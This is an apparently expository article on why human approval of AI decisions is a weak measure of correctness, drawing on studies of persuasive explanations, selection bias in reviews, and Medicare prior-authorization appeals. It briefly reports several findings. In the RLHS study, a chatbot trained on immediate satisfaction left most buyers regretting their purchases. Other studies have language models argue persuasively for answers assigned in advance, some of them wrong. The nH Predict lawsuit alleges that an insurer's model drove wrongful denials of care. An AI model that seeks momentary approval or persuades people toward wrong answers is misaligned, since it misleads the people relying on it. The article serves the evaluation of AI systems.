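People are also unreliable at recognizing and explaining their own choices. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped the choice in 200 trials. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some then gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

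Another difficulty is that Groschupp and colleagues, to keep the survey short, used a single question to ask whether participants agreed with the decision and its justification. Someone who accepted a refusal but spotted a mistake in the explanation had no accurate answer to give. When participants disagreed with a refusal of something they had allowed, half of their reasons concerned the app's functions or technical details, so some participants may have objected mainly to the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot distinguish genuine correctness from mere persuasiveness".

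### Switching to right and wrong advice

Experiments with known answers can measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this measure the "switch fraction".

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and a person had first chosen differently, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and a person had first chosen correctly, the person switched 20% of the time. People were therefore more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations, but these did not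 consistently make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

Text explanations can make people switch to an AI's suggestions more often without helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Overall, they switched to 48% of right suggestions and 34% of wrong ones. Among those who read text explanations and had no experience with AI, the rates were 76.7% and 73.3%. Experienced participants who read the same texts switched to 51.1% of right suggestions and 36.9% of wrong ones. The last two pairs of figures come from an exploratory analysis that split only 74 people by experience.

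The texts contained the same kind of information as a version that highlighted the important entries in the student's data. Text made people much more likely to switch than no explanation did, while highlighting had no clear effect. This suggests that presentation can change minds independently of content. However, the text explanations came in a later round of the study with a different AI, which may explain some of the difference.

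Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who took this test, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that task, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their own. This is another reason to be cautious about the 99.44% approval of agreed decisions in the permission study.

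Making explanations less persuasive may not help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about someone's income or school results. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. The neutral explanations most clearly increased how often people followed the AI. Accuracy did not improve, because people also followed wrong predictions more often, and that increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. This happened even though participants learned after every choice whether they had been correct.

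People can also make more accurate decisions without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for exactly three quarters of the listings. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be due to chance. The share of correct decisions rose by about 3 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that explanations had helped participants distinguish right advice from wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) explains that if an AI is usually right, people make better decisions simply by following it more often. Participants in the car study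 saw the advice from the start, so the rates at which they followed it include cases where they would have agreed with the AI anyway.

Half of the participants in that study also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. They followed the overall advice more often when the two assessments matched. They took a match as a sign that the advice was accurate, but the researchers had selected the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments matched.

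The strongest evidence for learning comes from logic questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations from a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. A reader can check a logical argument against the question on the page, but a claim about how an app handles location data is much harder to check.

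### How weakly approval tracks correctness

Let *h* be the chance that a reviewer sides with the AI in a disagreement where it is right, and *f* the chance that they side with it where it is wrong. With *d* as the share of disagreements in which the AI is right:

approval rate = dh + (1 − d)f = f + d(h − f)

Suppose people switch to right advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time. If the AI is right in 30% of disagreements, the approval rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 46%. If it is right in 70%, the approval rate is 54%. A 40-point difference in correctness therefore produces an 8-point difference in approval. If people initially agree with the AI on 70% of decisions, the adjusted score rises from 83.8% to 86.2%. If every agreed decision is right, true quality rises from 79% to 91%.

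The switch rates from the experiments give these results:

| Reviewers | Side with AI when right (*h*) | Side with AI when wrong (*f*) | Approval if AI is right in 30% of disagreements | Approval if AI is right in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| Berger and colleagues, people given advice | 34% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Spillner and colleagues, everyone | 48% | 34% | 38% | 44% |
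| Spillner and colleagues, text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 41% | 47% |
| Spillner and colleagues, text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74% | 76% |

Approval varies far more between groups of reviewers than it does with the AI's record. A poor AI that gives inexperienced readers written explanations would get 74% approval, while a good one advising the people in the ten datasets would get 30%.

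An evaluator who knows *h* and *f* can work backwards, much as with override rates:

d = (approval rate − f) / (h − f)

An approval rate near 50% from 195 verdicts has a margin of about 7 points either way. If the switch rates are 60% and 40%, dividing by their difference of 0.2 widens the margin to about 35 points on *d*.

Borrowed rates are no more reliable here than for overrides. For the 48.61% approval in the permission study, the invented rates give a *d* of 43%, while Spillner and colleagues' overall rates give 104%, which is impossible.

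An evaluator can measure *h* and *f* directly by having the AI argue for answers already known to be right or wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) did this with a ten-question quiz. A language model or a paid human tried to steer each participant towards an answer the researchers had assigned, and participants earned money for correct answers. For the permission assistant, an evaluator could use the 12 scenarios with an expected answer, giving some reviewers an argument for that answer and others an argument for its opposite.

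### Designs that separate learning from persuasion

The simplest change is to hide the AI's reasons from a random half of reviewers. Suppose that, when reviewers and the AI disagree, 50% of those who see the reasons then approve the AI's decision, compared with 30% of those who don't. The reasons then account for 20 points of approval. Where a baseline exists, the evaluator can check whether the extra approvals went to correct decisions. A third group should decide again without seeing the AI's choice, because some people change their answers whenever they reconsider, as participants in the apartment-estimate experiment did.

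Reviewers can also read reasons for both options. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. People consulted either a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, or two AIs that argued for opposite answers. They judged the claims more accurately after the debates than after consulting the single adviser. This advantage was less certain among people skeptical of the scientific consensus, whose accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with a single adviser.

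For a permission request, the model could write the best cases for allowing and denying access, and the owner could read both before learning which option the assistant chose. A capable model might make a bad option look respectable, though. In the single-adviser sessions of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the AI had to defend its assigned statement to the end, even if the statement contradicted its prior knowledge. Weaker models in that study did not benefit from debate as people did, so an evaluator can't safely save money by using them as judges.

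Berger and colleagues propose another option, which is much like the adjusted agreement score. A person and an AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. In the ten datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong.

The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. At the measured rates, the blind judges would have approved about 64% of its answers, while people reconsidering their own choices would have approved only about 29%. The blind judges' figure is close to the truth partly by luck. When the AI was wrong, they still sided with it more than half the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. If the AI had been right in only 30% of disagreements, they would still have approved 58% of its answers. Blind judging also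 required a second person for between 22% and 49% of the cases in each dataset. It works best when there is an outside standard for the right answer, because a stranger can't know whether a phone owner minds sharing their calendar.

When the owner's own preference is the standard, the evaluator can ask again once the owner has lived with the decision. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this with 200 people who used a chatbot to choose products that had to meet a given requirement. One chatbot's training had rewarded it for immediate satisfaction, the other's for satisfaction after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating:

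| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings gave no hint that one chatbot was much worse than the other. The second ratings did, because buyers had learned new facts by then. A delay alone might not have the same effect. An owner who never learns what a game did with their contacts could give the same mistaken approval a month later.

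## Do the reviewed disagreements resemble the unreviewed ones?

An adjusted agreement score could be wrong even if reviewers judged every case perfectly, because the evaluator extrapolates from the disagreements they reviewed to the ones they didn't. The permission study produced about 4,343 disagreements in which one side allowed a request and the other denied it. Participants reviewed 611 of them, or 14%. Groschupp and colleagues assumed that participants would have sided with the assistant equally often in the other 86%.

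For any group of decisions with its own approval rate, the rate among the reviewed disagreements has to equal the rate that reviewers would have produced on the unreviewed ones. Individual cases can differ as long as the averages match. If *f* is the share of disagreements that people reviewed, a mismatch shifts the score by

(1 − a)(1 − f)(approval on reviewed cases − approval on unreviewed cases)

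In the permission study, (1 − a)(1 − f) is 0.296 × 0.859, or about 0.25. If participants would have sided with the assistant 10 percentage points less often in the disagreements they never saw than in the ones they reviewed, the score is 2.5 points too high.

Nobody can observe the approval rate on unreviewed cases. But an evaluator can check whether a recorded feature differs between the reviewed and unreviewed cases, and whether approval varies with that feature among the reviewed ones. The feature distorts the pooled rate only if both are true.

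### How the permission study chose its cases

The researchers chose at most eight decisions for each participant to review, so participants could not pick the ones that annoyed them. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked users of an online radio service to rate randomly chosen songs. These ratings differed markedly from ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, and many users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

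The permission study aimed to include both agreed and disagreed decisions, but the paper doesn't explain how it selected from a participant's disagreements. Its published figures still allow two checks.

The reviewed disagreements closely match the full set in direction. The participant had allowed access and the assistant had refused it in 64% of the reviewed disagreements and 65% of all disagreements. This matters because participants approved the assistant's refusals far more often than its permissions (61% compared with 27%), so a lopsided selection would have greatly distorted the pooled approval rate. Correcting for direction moves that rate only from 48.6% to 48.9%.

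The selection was much less balanced by type of request. Participants reviewed about one in 16 of the no-scenario disagreements and one in three of the rest. Groschupp and colleagues don't publish an approval rate that corrects for this, but it follows from their percentages:

| Requests | All disagreements | Share of total | Approval on review | Approvals if the rate holds for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
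| No scenario | 3,039 | 70% | 54.87% | 1,668 |
| Discretionary | 786 | 18% | 41.14% | 323 |
| Essential | 79 | 2% | 36.00% | 28 |
| Sensitive | 439 | 10% | 52.74% | 232 |
| Total | 4,343 | 100% | | 2,251 |

Dividing 2,251 by 4,343 gives an approval rate of about 52%, compared with the pooled rate of 48.6%. This gap explains why the two overall scores calculated earlier differ (85.7% and 84.8%).

Some of this correction may be noise. Participants sided with the assistant in 55% of the no-scenario disagreements they reviewed and about 46% of the other disagreements they reviewed. This 9-point gap has a margin of error of more than 8 points, even if each verdict is treated as independent. The paper's four separate scores don't need the correction, because the researchers calculated each one from verdicts on a single type of request.

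### The same number of reviews for everyone

A limit on reviews per person spreads the work fairly, but people who often disagree with the AI then have a smaller share of their disagreements reviewed.

Suppose Anna and Ben each decide 40 requests. The assistant disagrees with Anna on 4 and with Ben on 20, so it agrees with them on 56 of 80, or 70%. Anna reviews all 4 of her disagreements and sides with the assistant in 3. Ben reviews 4 of his 20 and sides with it in 1.

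An evaluator who pools the verdicts finds 4 approvals in 8, which gives an approval rate of 50% and a score of 85%. But Anna's verdicts cover all her disagreements, while each of Ben's represents five of his. If Ben would have approved a quarter of all 20, he would have approved 5. Adding Anna's 3 gives 8 approvals in 24, which lowers the approval rate to 33% and the score to 80%.

Participants in the permission study differed at least this much, with the assistant's agreement with individual participants ranging from 21.95% to 100%. Nobody decided more than 52 requests, so 21.95% must be 9 matches in 41 decisions. That participant disagreed with the assistant 32 times and reviewed at most eight of those disagreements. The average participant disagreed about 14 times and reviewed two.

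Whether this made the published scores too high depends on how people with many disagreements responded when they reviewed the assistant's decisions. Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten participants whose agreement fell most when the assistant used their privacy statements, and found that some had written statements that contradicted their choices. If these people's choices reflected what they really wanted, their statements described them badly, and they would probably reject decisions based on those statements. If they chose carelessly but meant what they wrote, they might readily accept the decisions. The researchers could find out by comparing approval rates among participants with few and many disagreements, but the paper doesn't report this.

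### Post-stratification

The calculation by type of request is post-stratification, which survey researchers use when their respondents don't match the population. The evaluator has to know the group of every disagreement, both reviewed and unreviewed, and the method fails if the reviewed cases within a group are not representative of that group.

Smaller groups make it more plausible that the cases within a group are alike, but they leave fewer verdicts in each. Dividing the permission study by participant, direction and type of request would create 2,456 groups for 611 verdicts, so at least three quarters of the groups would have none. Statisticians often use partial pooling for this problem, which pulls the estimate for a group with few verdicts towards the average of all groups.

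Morandi and Viswanathan tested both approaches on chatbot answers. They took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, treated those scores as correct, and simulated users who gave feedback on some of the answers. An algorithm sorted the answers by topic. 62.5% of the answers were good according to GPT-4's scores.

| Who gave feedback | Error of the plain average | Error after weighting by topic |
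|---|---|---|
| Depended only on the topic | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Dissatisfied users up to 10 times as likely | 36 points | 25 points |

Weighting by topic worked almost perfectly when feedback depended only on the topic. When dissatisfied users responded more often, the weighted estimate was 38%, far below the true 62.5%. Partial pooling did no better, estimating 36% with a 95% interval from 33% to 40%. The interval missed the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation. An evaluator with real feedback would see only a narrow interval and have no reason to distrust it.

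The algorithm also failed to assign a topic to almost half of the answers, which the researchers dropped. A product team that dropped its unsorted conversations would get an estimate only for the ones that are easy to sort. Permission requests don't have this problem because each one specifies an app and a permission.

### Weighting each verdict

An evaluator can weight each verdict by the inverse of the case's chance of review instead of sorting cases into groups. A disagreement that had a one-in-five chance of review counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar cases that nobody reviewed.

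All of Anna's disagreements were reviewed, so each of her verdicts has a weight of 1. Each of Ben's had a 4 in 20 chance of review, so each of his verdicts has a weight of 5. The weighted approvals total 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8 out of 24, the same 33% as before. The two methods always give the same answer if the evaluator uses the share of cases reviewed in each group as the review probability.

Weighting becomes more useful when the chance of review depends on many facts. The evaluator can then fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts which disagreements people reviewed. A company that itself selects the cases for review can skip this step by recording the probabilities it used.

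If the company doesn't know the probabilities, the model has to include every recorded fact that affects both review and approval. Each disagreement must also have some chance of being reviewed. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) make both assumptions in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, where they use incomplete outcomes to estimate how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. They call the second assumption, that every outcome has some chance of being observed, "strict overlap".

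Very small review probabilities can also make the estimate unreliable. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of its turns, so an average click would have to represent about 170 turns. A click in a situation where users hardly ever respond could represent thousands and dominate the estimate.

The cost in precision is easy to calculate. If *w* stands for the weights, the verdicts carry about as much information as this number of equally weighted ones:

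effective number = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the permission study, each verdict on a no-scenario disagreement has a weight of about 15.6, and every other verdict has a weight of about 3.1. Because the weights are unequal, the 611 verdicts give only about as much precision as 367 evenly spread ones, and the margin of error on the approval rate grows from about 4 points to 5.

Weighting can make an estimate worse. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) simulated ratings of how helpful chatbot answers were, on a scale from 1 to 100. A plain average of the available ratings was off from the true mean by 1.3 points, while inverse probability weighting was off by 25.5. The paper's version of weighting divides the weighted total by the number of cases, so estimated weights that are too large or too small on average shift the whole result. Dividing by the sum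 of the weights avoids that error but doesn't correct weights that favor the wrong cases.

### Verification bias and the Begg and Greenes correction

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. It arises when a patient's result on a new test affects whether they also get the reference test. When the reference test is invasive, doctors are reluctant to order it for someone whose first result was negative, so they verify positive results far more often than negative ones.

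Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through an example with a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Of 2,688 patients who had the scan, only 471 went on to have an angiography, an invasive test that shows whether an artery has narrowed. The last two columns use a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983:

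| Scan | All patients | Had angiography | Found ill | Found healthy | Estimated ill, all patients | Estimated healthy, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 | 232 | 650 | 773 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 | 39 | 144 | 1,121 |
| Total | 2,688 | 471 | 200 | 271 | 794 | 1,894 |

Among the 471 verified patients, the scan detected 195 of the 200 who were ill, a sensitivity of 97.5%. It was negative for only 39 of the 271 who were healthy, a specificity of 14.4%. Doctors had verified 30% of the positive scans but only 3.5% of the negative ones, so the count left out most of the missed illnesses and most of the correct negatives.

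Begg and Greenes apply the share of verified patients who were ill in each row to everyone in that row. Of the 427 verified patients with a positive scan, 195 were ill, which implies that about 650 of all 1,423 patients with a positive scan were ill. Of the 44 verified patients with a negative scan, 5 were ill, which implies about 144 of all 1,265. Sensitivity is then 650 out of 794, or 81.9%, and specificity is 1,121 out of 1,894, or 59.2%. The estimated share of all patients whom the scan classified correctly rises from 50% to 66%.

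The correction doesn't change the proportions within each row, so the share of patients with a positive scan who are ill stays at about 46%. Similarly, an evaluator can estimate how often owners approve of the assistant's refusals from the reviewed refusals alone, provided they are typical of all refusals. Estimating what share of unwanted requests the assistant catches also requires verdicts on requests it allowed. If owners mostly review refusals, the uncorrected estimate of that share will be too high, as it was for the scan.

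To use the correction, researchers need the scan result of every patient, including those who never had an angiography. They also have to assume that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors did not choose sicker or healthier ones for angiography. They can relax this assumption by including other recorded facts about the patients. When Arifin and Yusof included whether patients were 60 or older, the estimated sensitivity rose to 84.0%. They also fitted a model in which the illness itself could affect which patients were chosen, and the estimate was 71.2%. All three estimates come from the same patients and differ only in what the researchers assumed about how doctors chose patients for angiography.

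The result also depends heavily on the five ill patients with a negative scan. With four such patients among the 44, sensitivity would be 85%, and with six it would be 79%. The 95% interval runs from 68% to 93%, much wider than the uncorrected interval of 95% to almost 100%.

In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the same correction lowered the sensitivity of a breast cancer test from 97% to 86% but hardly changed its specificity.

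Such corrections are still rare in practice. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* found 51 statistical methods for studies in which some patients don't get the reference test, and described their clinical use as limited. It suggests that the methods may be too complex, or that the mathematicians who develop them have too little contact with clinicians. Complexity doesn't justify ignoring Begg and Greenes' basic correction, which takes a few minutes with a calculator.

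### Predicting the missing verdicts

Another way to handle unreviewed disagreements is to predict how people would have judged them. The evaluator trains a model on the reviewed cases, uses it to predict a verdict for every disagreement and averages the predictions, so the model's errors carry over into the average.

Doubly robust estimation combines predictions with weights. With *N* as the number of all disagreements, the estimate is:

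approval rate = average prediction for all disagreements + (1/N) × sum over reviewed cases of [weight × (actual verdict − predicted verdict)]

An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The second part measures how far off the predictions were for the reviewed disagreements, and uses the weights to extend that correction to all disagreements.

Anna and Ben's 24 disagreements show where the name comes from. For each of Anna's cases, the correct prediction is a 75% chance of approval and the correct weight is 1. For each of Ben's, they are 25% and 5. An evaluator who knew nothing about either person might predict 50% for every case and give every verdict a weight of 3.

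| Predictions | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 50% | −16.7 points | 33.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 33.3% | 0 | 33.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The estimate is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct. With real data neither will be exactly right, but the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two fairly good models can together give a very good estimate.

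Guerdan and colleagues adapted the method to ratings of AI systems. They prompt a language model to rate each answer as a person of a given age, sex and background would. A second model learns from real human ratings how much to rely on these simulated ones, and makes the predictions. The weights correct for raters who dropped out, and for differences between the raters and conversations in the study and those expected when the system is in use.

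They compared methods on purely artificial data and on two collections of chatbot conversations, PRISM and DICES. The figures show how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating, which a sound method should achieve about 95% of the time:

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
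| Prediction alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ in how the researchers obtained the weights. The usual approach separately estimates how common a case is in actual use and how likely a rater was to finish, then divides. Because conversations can differ in so many ways, the result can vary greatly. Learning the weight in one step made it more stable.

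This is strong evidence for combining the two approaches, though the tests were partly artificial. GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings for PRISM. For DICES, 25 people rated each of 300 conversations, but for the main comparison the researchers made the imitated ratings by adding controlled errors to the real ones. When they used actual language models on DICES, the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.43 with people's. Even then, the doubly robust intervals contained the true average markedly more often than those of a leading alternative that didn't correct for biased sampling.

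For the permission assistant, a language model could read an owner's privacy statement and predict the owner's verdict on each unreviewed disagreement. If that model overlooks the same things the assistant does, it will predict too many approvals. The reviewed cases would reveal the excess, and the correction would remove it if the weights were right.

Guerdan and colleagues also have to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those in the study and those outside it would give the same answer the same average rating. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) and *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) both point out that, without some such assumption, the collected ratings alone generally can't determine the true average.

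### When the AI's own decision hides the evidence

In machine learning, the problem is called selective labels, after a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, and it arises when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail, where nobody sees how a detained person would have behaved if released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which is about predicting acute heart disease, describes verification bias as the closely related problem in medicine.

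The permission study mostly avoided selective labels, because the researchers could ask about both refusals and permissions. The owners of a deployed assistant, however, are more likely to notice a wrong refusal than a wrong permission.

Suppose owners review a random sample of the refusals they disagree with, but never notice a permission they would have denied. At the rates from the permission study, the evaluator would find 61% approval and calculate a score of 88%. With both kinds of disagreement in their true proportions, approval is 49% and the score is 85%. Post-stratification can't correct this, because it reweights existing verdicts and the unnoticed permissions have none. A prediction model could estimate approval for those permissions, but it would have learned only from refusals, which owners accepted more than twice as often as permissions. The evaluator would have to show owners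 some of the unnoticed permissions and ask for their verdicts.

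## What do appeals reveal about decisions nobody contested?

Many institutions learn about their mistakes only when someone objects. US health insurance is a well-documented example. Older Americans can get Medicare, their public health insurance, through a private insurer under a program called Medicare Advantage. Many treatments need the insurer's permission in advance, which is called prior authorization. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal, and the insurer reconsiders.

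In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

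An adjusted agreement score for these decisions treats the doctor's request as the person's first choice, which gives an initial agreement rate of 92.3%. The approval rate on review is 19.3%, the share of appeals in which the refusal stood. The adjusted score is 92.3 + 7.7 × 0.193, or 93.8%.

A newer analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), gives an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean insurers have become more accurate, because the figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers. The rules behind the new data also don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% of appeals may have rejected hundreds or received none.

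### From 8% to 98%

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. People appeal 100 of them, and the insurer overturns 80. If every appeal ends in the right decision, 80 of the appealed denials were wrong, but nobody has checked the other 900. The error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 900 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. An evaluator who reports it as 80% is assuming that the uncontested denials were wrong as often as the contested ones.

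The same calculation gives wide ranges for real denials. The table includes traditional Medicare, the government-run version, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services:

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
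| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% to 86% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1% to 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% to 99% |

The figures for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The other figures come from KFF.

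An adjusted agreement score largely hides this uncertainty. If between 9% and 98% of Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, and every approval was right, then between 92.5% and 99.3% of all decisions were right. That range is narrow only because insurers approve most requests. A patient whose insurer has refused treatment needs to know what share of denials are wrong, and appeals barely narrow that down.

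### What an overturned denial proves

The ranges assume that appeals always end in the right decision. KFF points out that an insurer may overturn a denial because the first request lacked the documents needed to justify the service. UnitedHealth Group (2024), the parent company of the largest US health insurer, stated that about half of the medical claims it doesn't pay at first fail because of administrative errors such as missing documents. The figure is the company's own and covers claims for payment rather than requests for permission, but documents can be missing from either.

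If the missing document shows that the patient needed the treatment, the denial was medically wrong, but the reviewer may have applied the rules correctly to the file they had. A developer testing software that reads those files would want to separate reversals based on new documents from reversals based on the original file, because better software can't prevent the first kind.

The rules for appeals may also affect how many appealed denials insurers overturn. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and the plans people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act (ACA) have no such automatic review. In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in ACA plans. According to KFF, the inspector general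 has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers look more closely at the first appeal. If so, part of the difference reflects the appeals process and not how often the first decisions were wrong.

An upheld denial isn't always right either. Among the six Medicare Advantage insurers, the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 40% to more than 90%. Some insurers with low rates may make better first decisions, but others may be more reluctant to admit a mistake.

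### A random sample of denials

Inspectors can avoid depending on appeals by reviewing a random sample of denials. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 qualified for the study. Experts in Medicare's rules read the files. When the question was medical, a doctor judged whether the patient needed the service, and a panel of three had to agree before it counted as necessary.

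An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). Insurers had reversed some of these denials within three months, equal to 2.8% of all denials. Of every 1,000 denials, then, about 133 were wrong, and insurers corrected about 28 of them and left about 105 in place.

In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. An evaluator who used that share as the error rate for all denials would have reported a rate about six times as high as the inspectors' figure.

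Selection alone could explain the gap only if people were very good at choosing which denials to appeal. In a random sample, the odds that a denial was wrong were 13.3 to 86.7, or 0.153. Among appealed denials, an 80% overturn rate means odds of 4, which is 26 times as high. People would therefore have to appeal wrong denials at 26 times the rate of right ones. Since they appealed 7.5% of all denials in 2019, they would also have to win reversals of 6% of all denials, or about 45% of the wrong ones. The inspectors found that insurers had reversed only about 21% of the wrong ones.

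Many appeals therefore probably succeeded against denials that the inspectors would not have called wrong, perhaps because new documents had arrived. The comparison is rough because the interval around the 2.8% is 1.4% to 5.7%, and because the appeals data cover all Medicare Advantage insurers for a year, while the sample covers 15 of them for a week.

The inspectors also examined denied payment requests and found mistakes that insurers had missed. One insurer's software had selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider seem to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the mistake only after the inspectors asked for data, and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

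### The 90% error rate of nH Predict

A widely quoted error rate for an AI system in health insurance also comes from appeals. The system, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar patients in a database of six million. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued the companies. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the companies used a model they "know has a 90% error rate".

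The plaintiffs base this figure on their allegation, later in the document, that "over 90 percent of patient claim denials are reversed" through an internal appeal or by a federal administrative judge. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't confirm from its own knowledge. The allegation can apply only to denials that people contested, although its wording covers all denials, because the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reads it the same way. Together, the two figures would mean that appeals had shown 0.18% of denials to be wrong and left 99.8% unexamined.

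The plaintiffs' footnote for the 0.2% cites a KFF study of ACA plans in 2021. Those plans are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage, where people appeal far more often. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both figures and adds that insurers reverse over 80% of prior authorization denials on appeal.

Later official data support the plaintiffs' claim about appeals, at least for admissions to skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG found that in June 2024, insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cites a rate of 99.7% for UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. The plaintiffs' conclusion about the model doesn't follow from these rates, because they don't cover uncontested denials or approvals.

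The two sides also dispute whether the model made the decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson said the company did not use the model to decide coverage, The Hospitalist reported. Insurers told the Senate subcommittee that human reviewers made all final denials, but the subcommittee documented ways employees may have been under pressure to follow the software's recommendations. The plaintiffs allege that staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.

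If nH Predict estimates 20 days and a reviewer ends coverage after 14, a successful appeal shows a mistake by the reviewer, not the model. If the reviewer ends coverage on day 20 because of the estimate, a successful appeal may show that both were wrong. To measure the model's accuracy, an evaluator would have to compare its estimates with the care patients needed, including patients who were never denied coverage.

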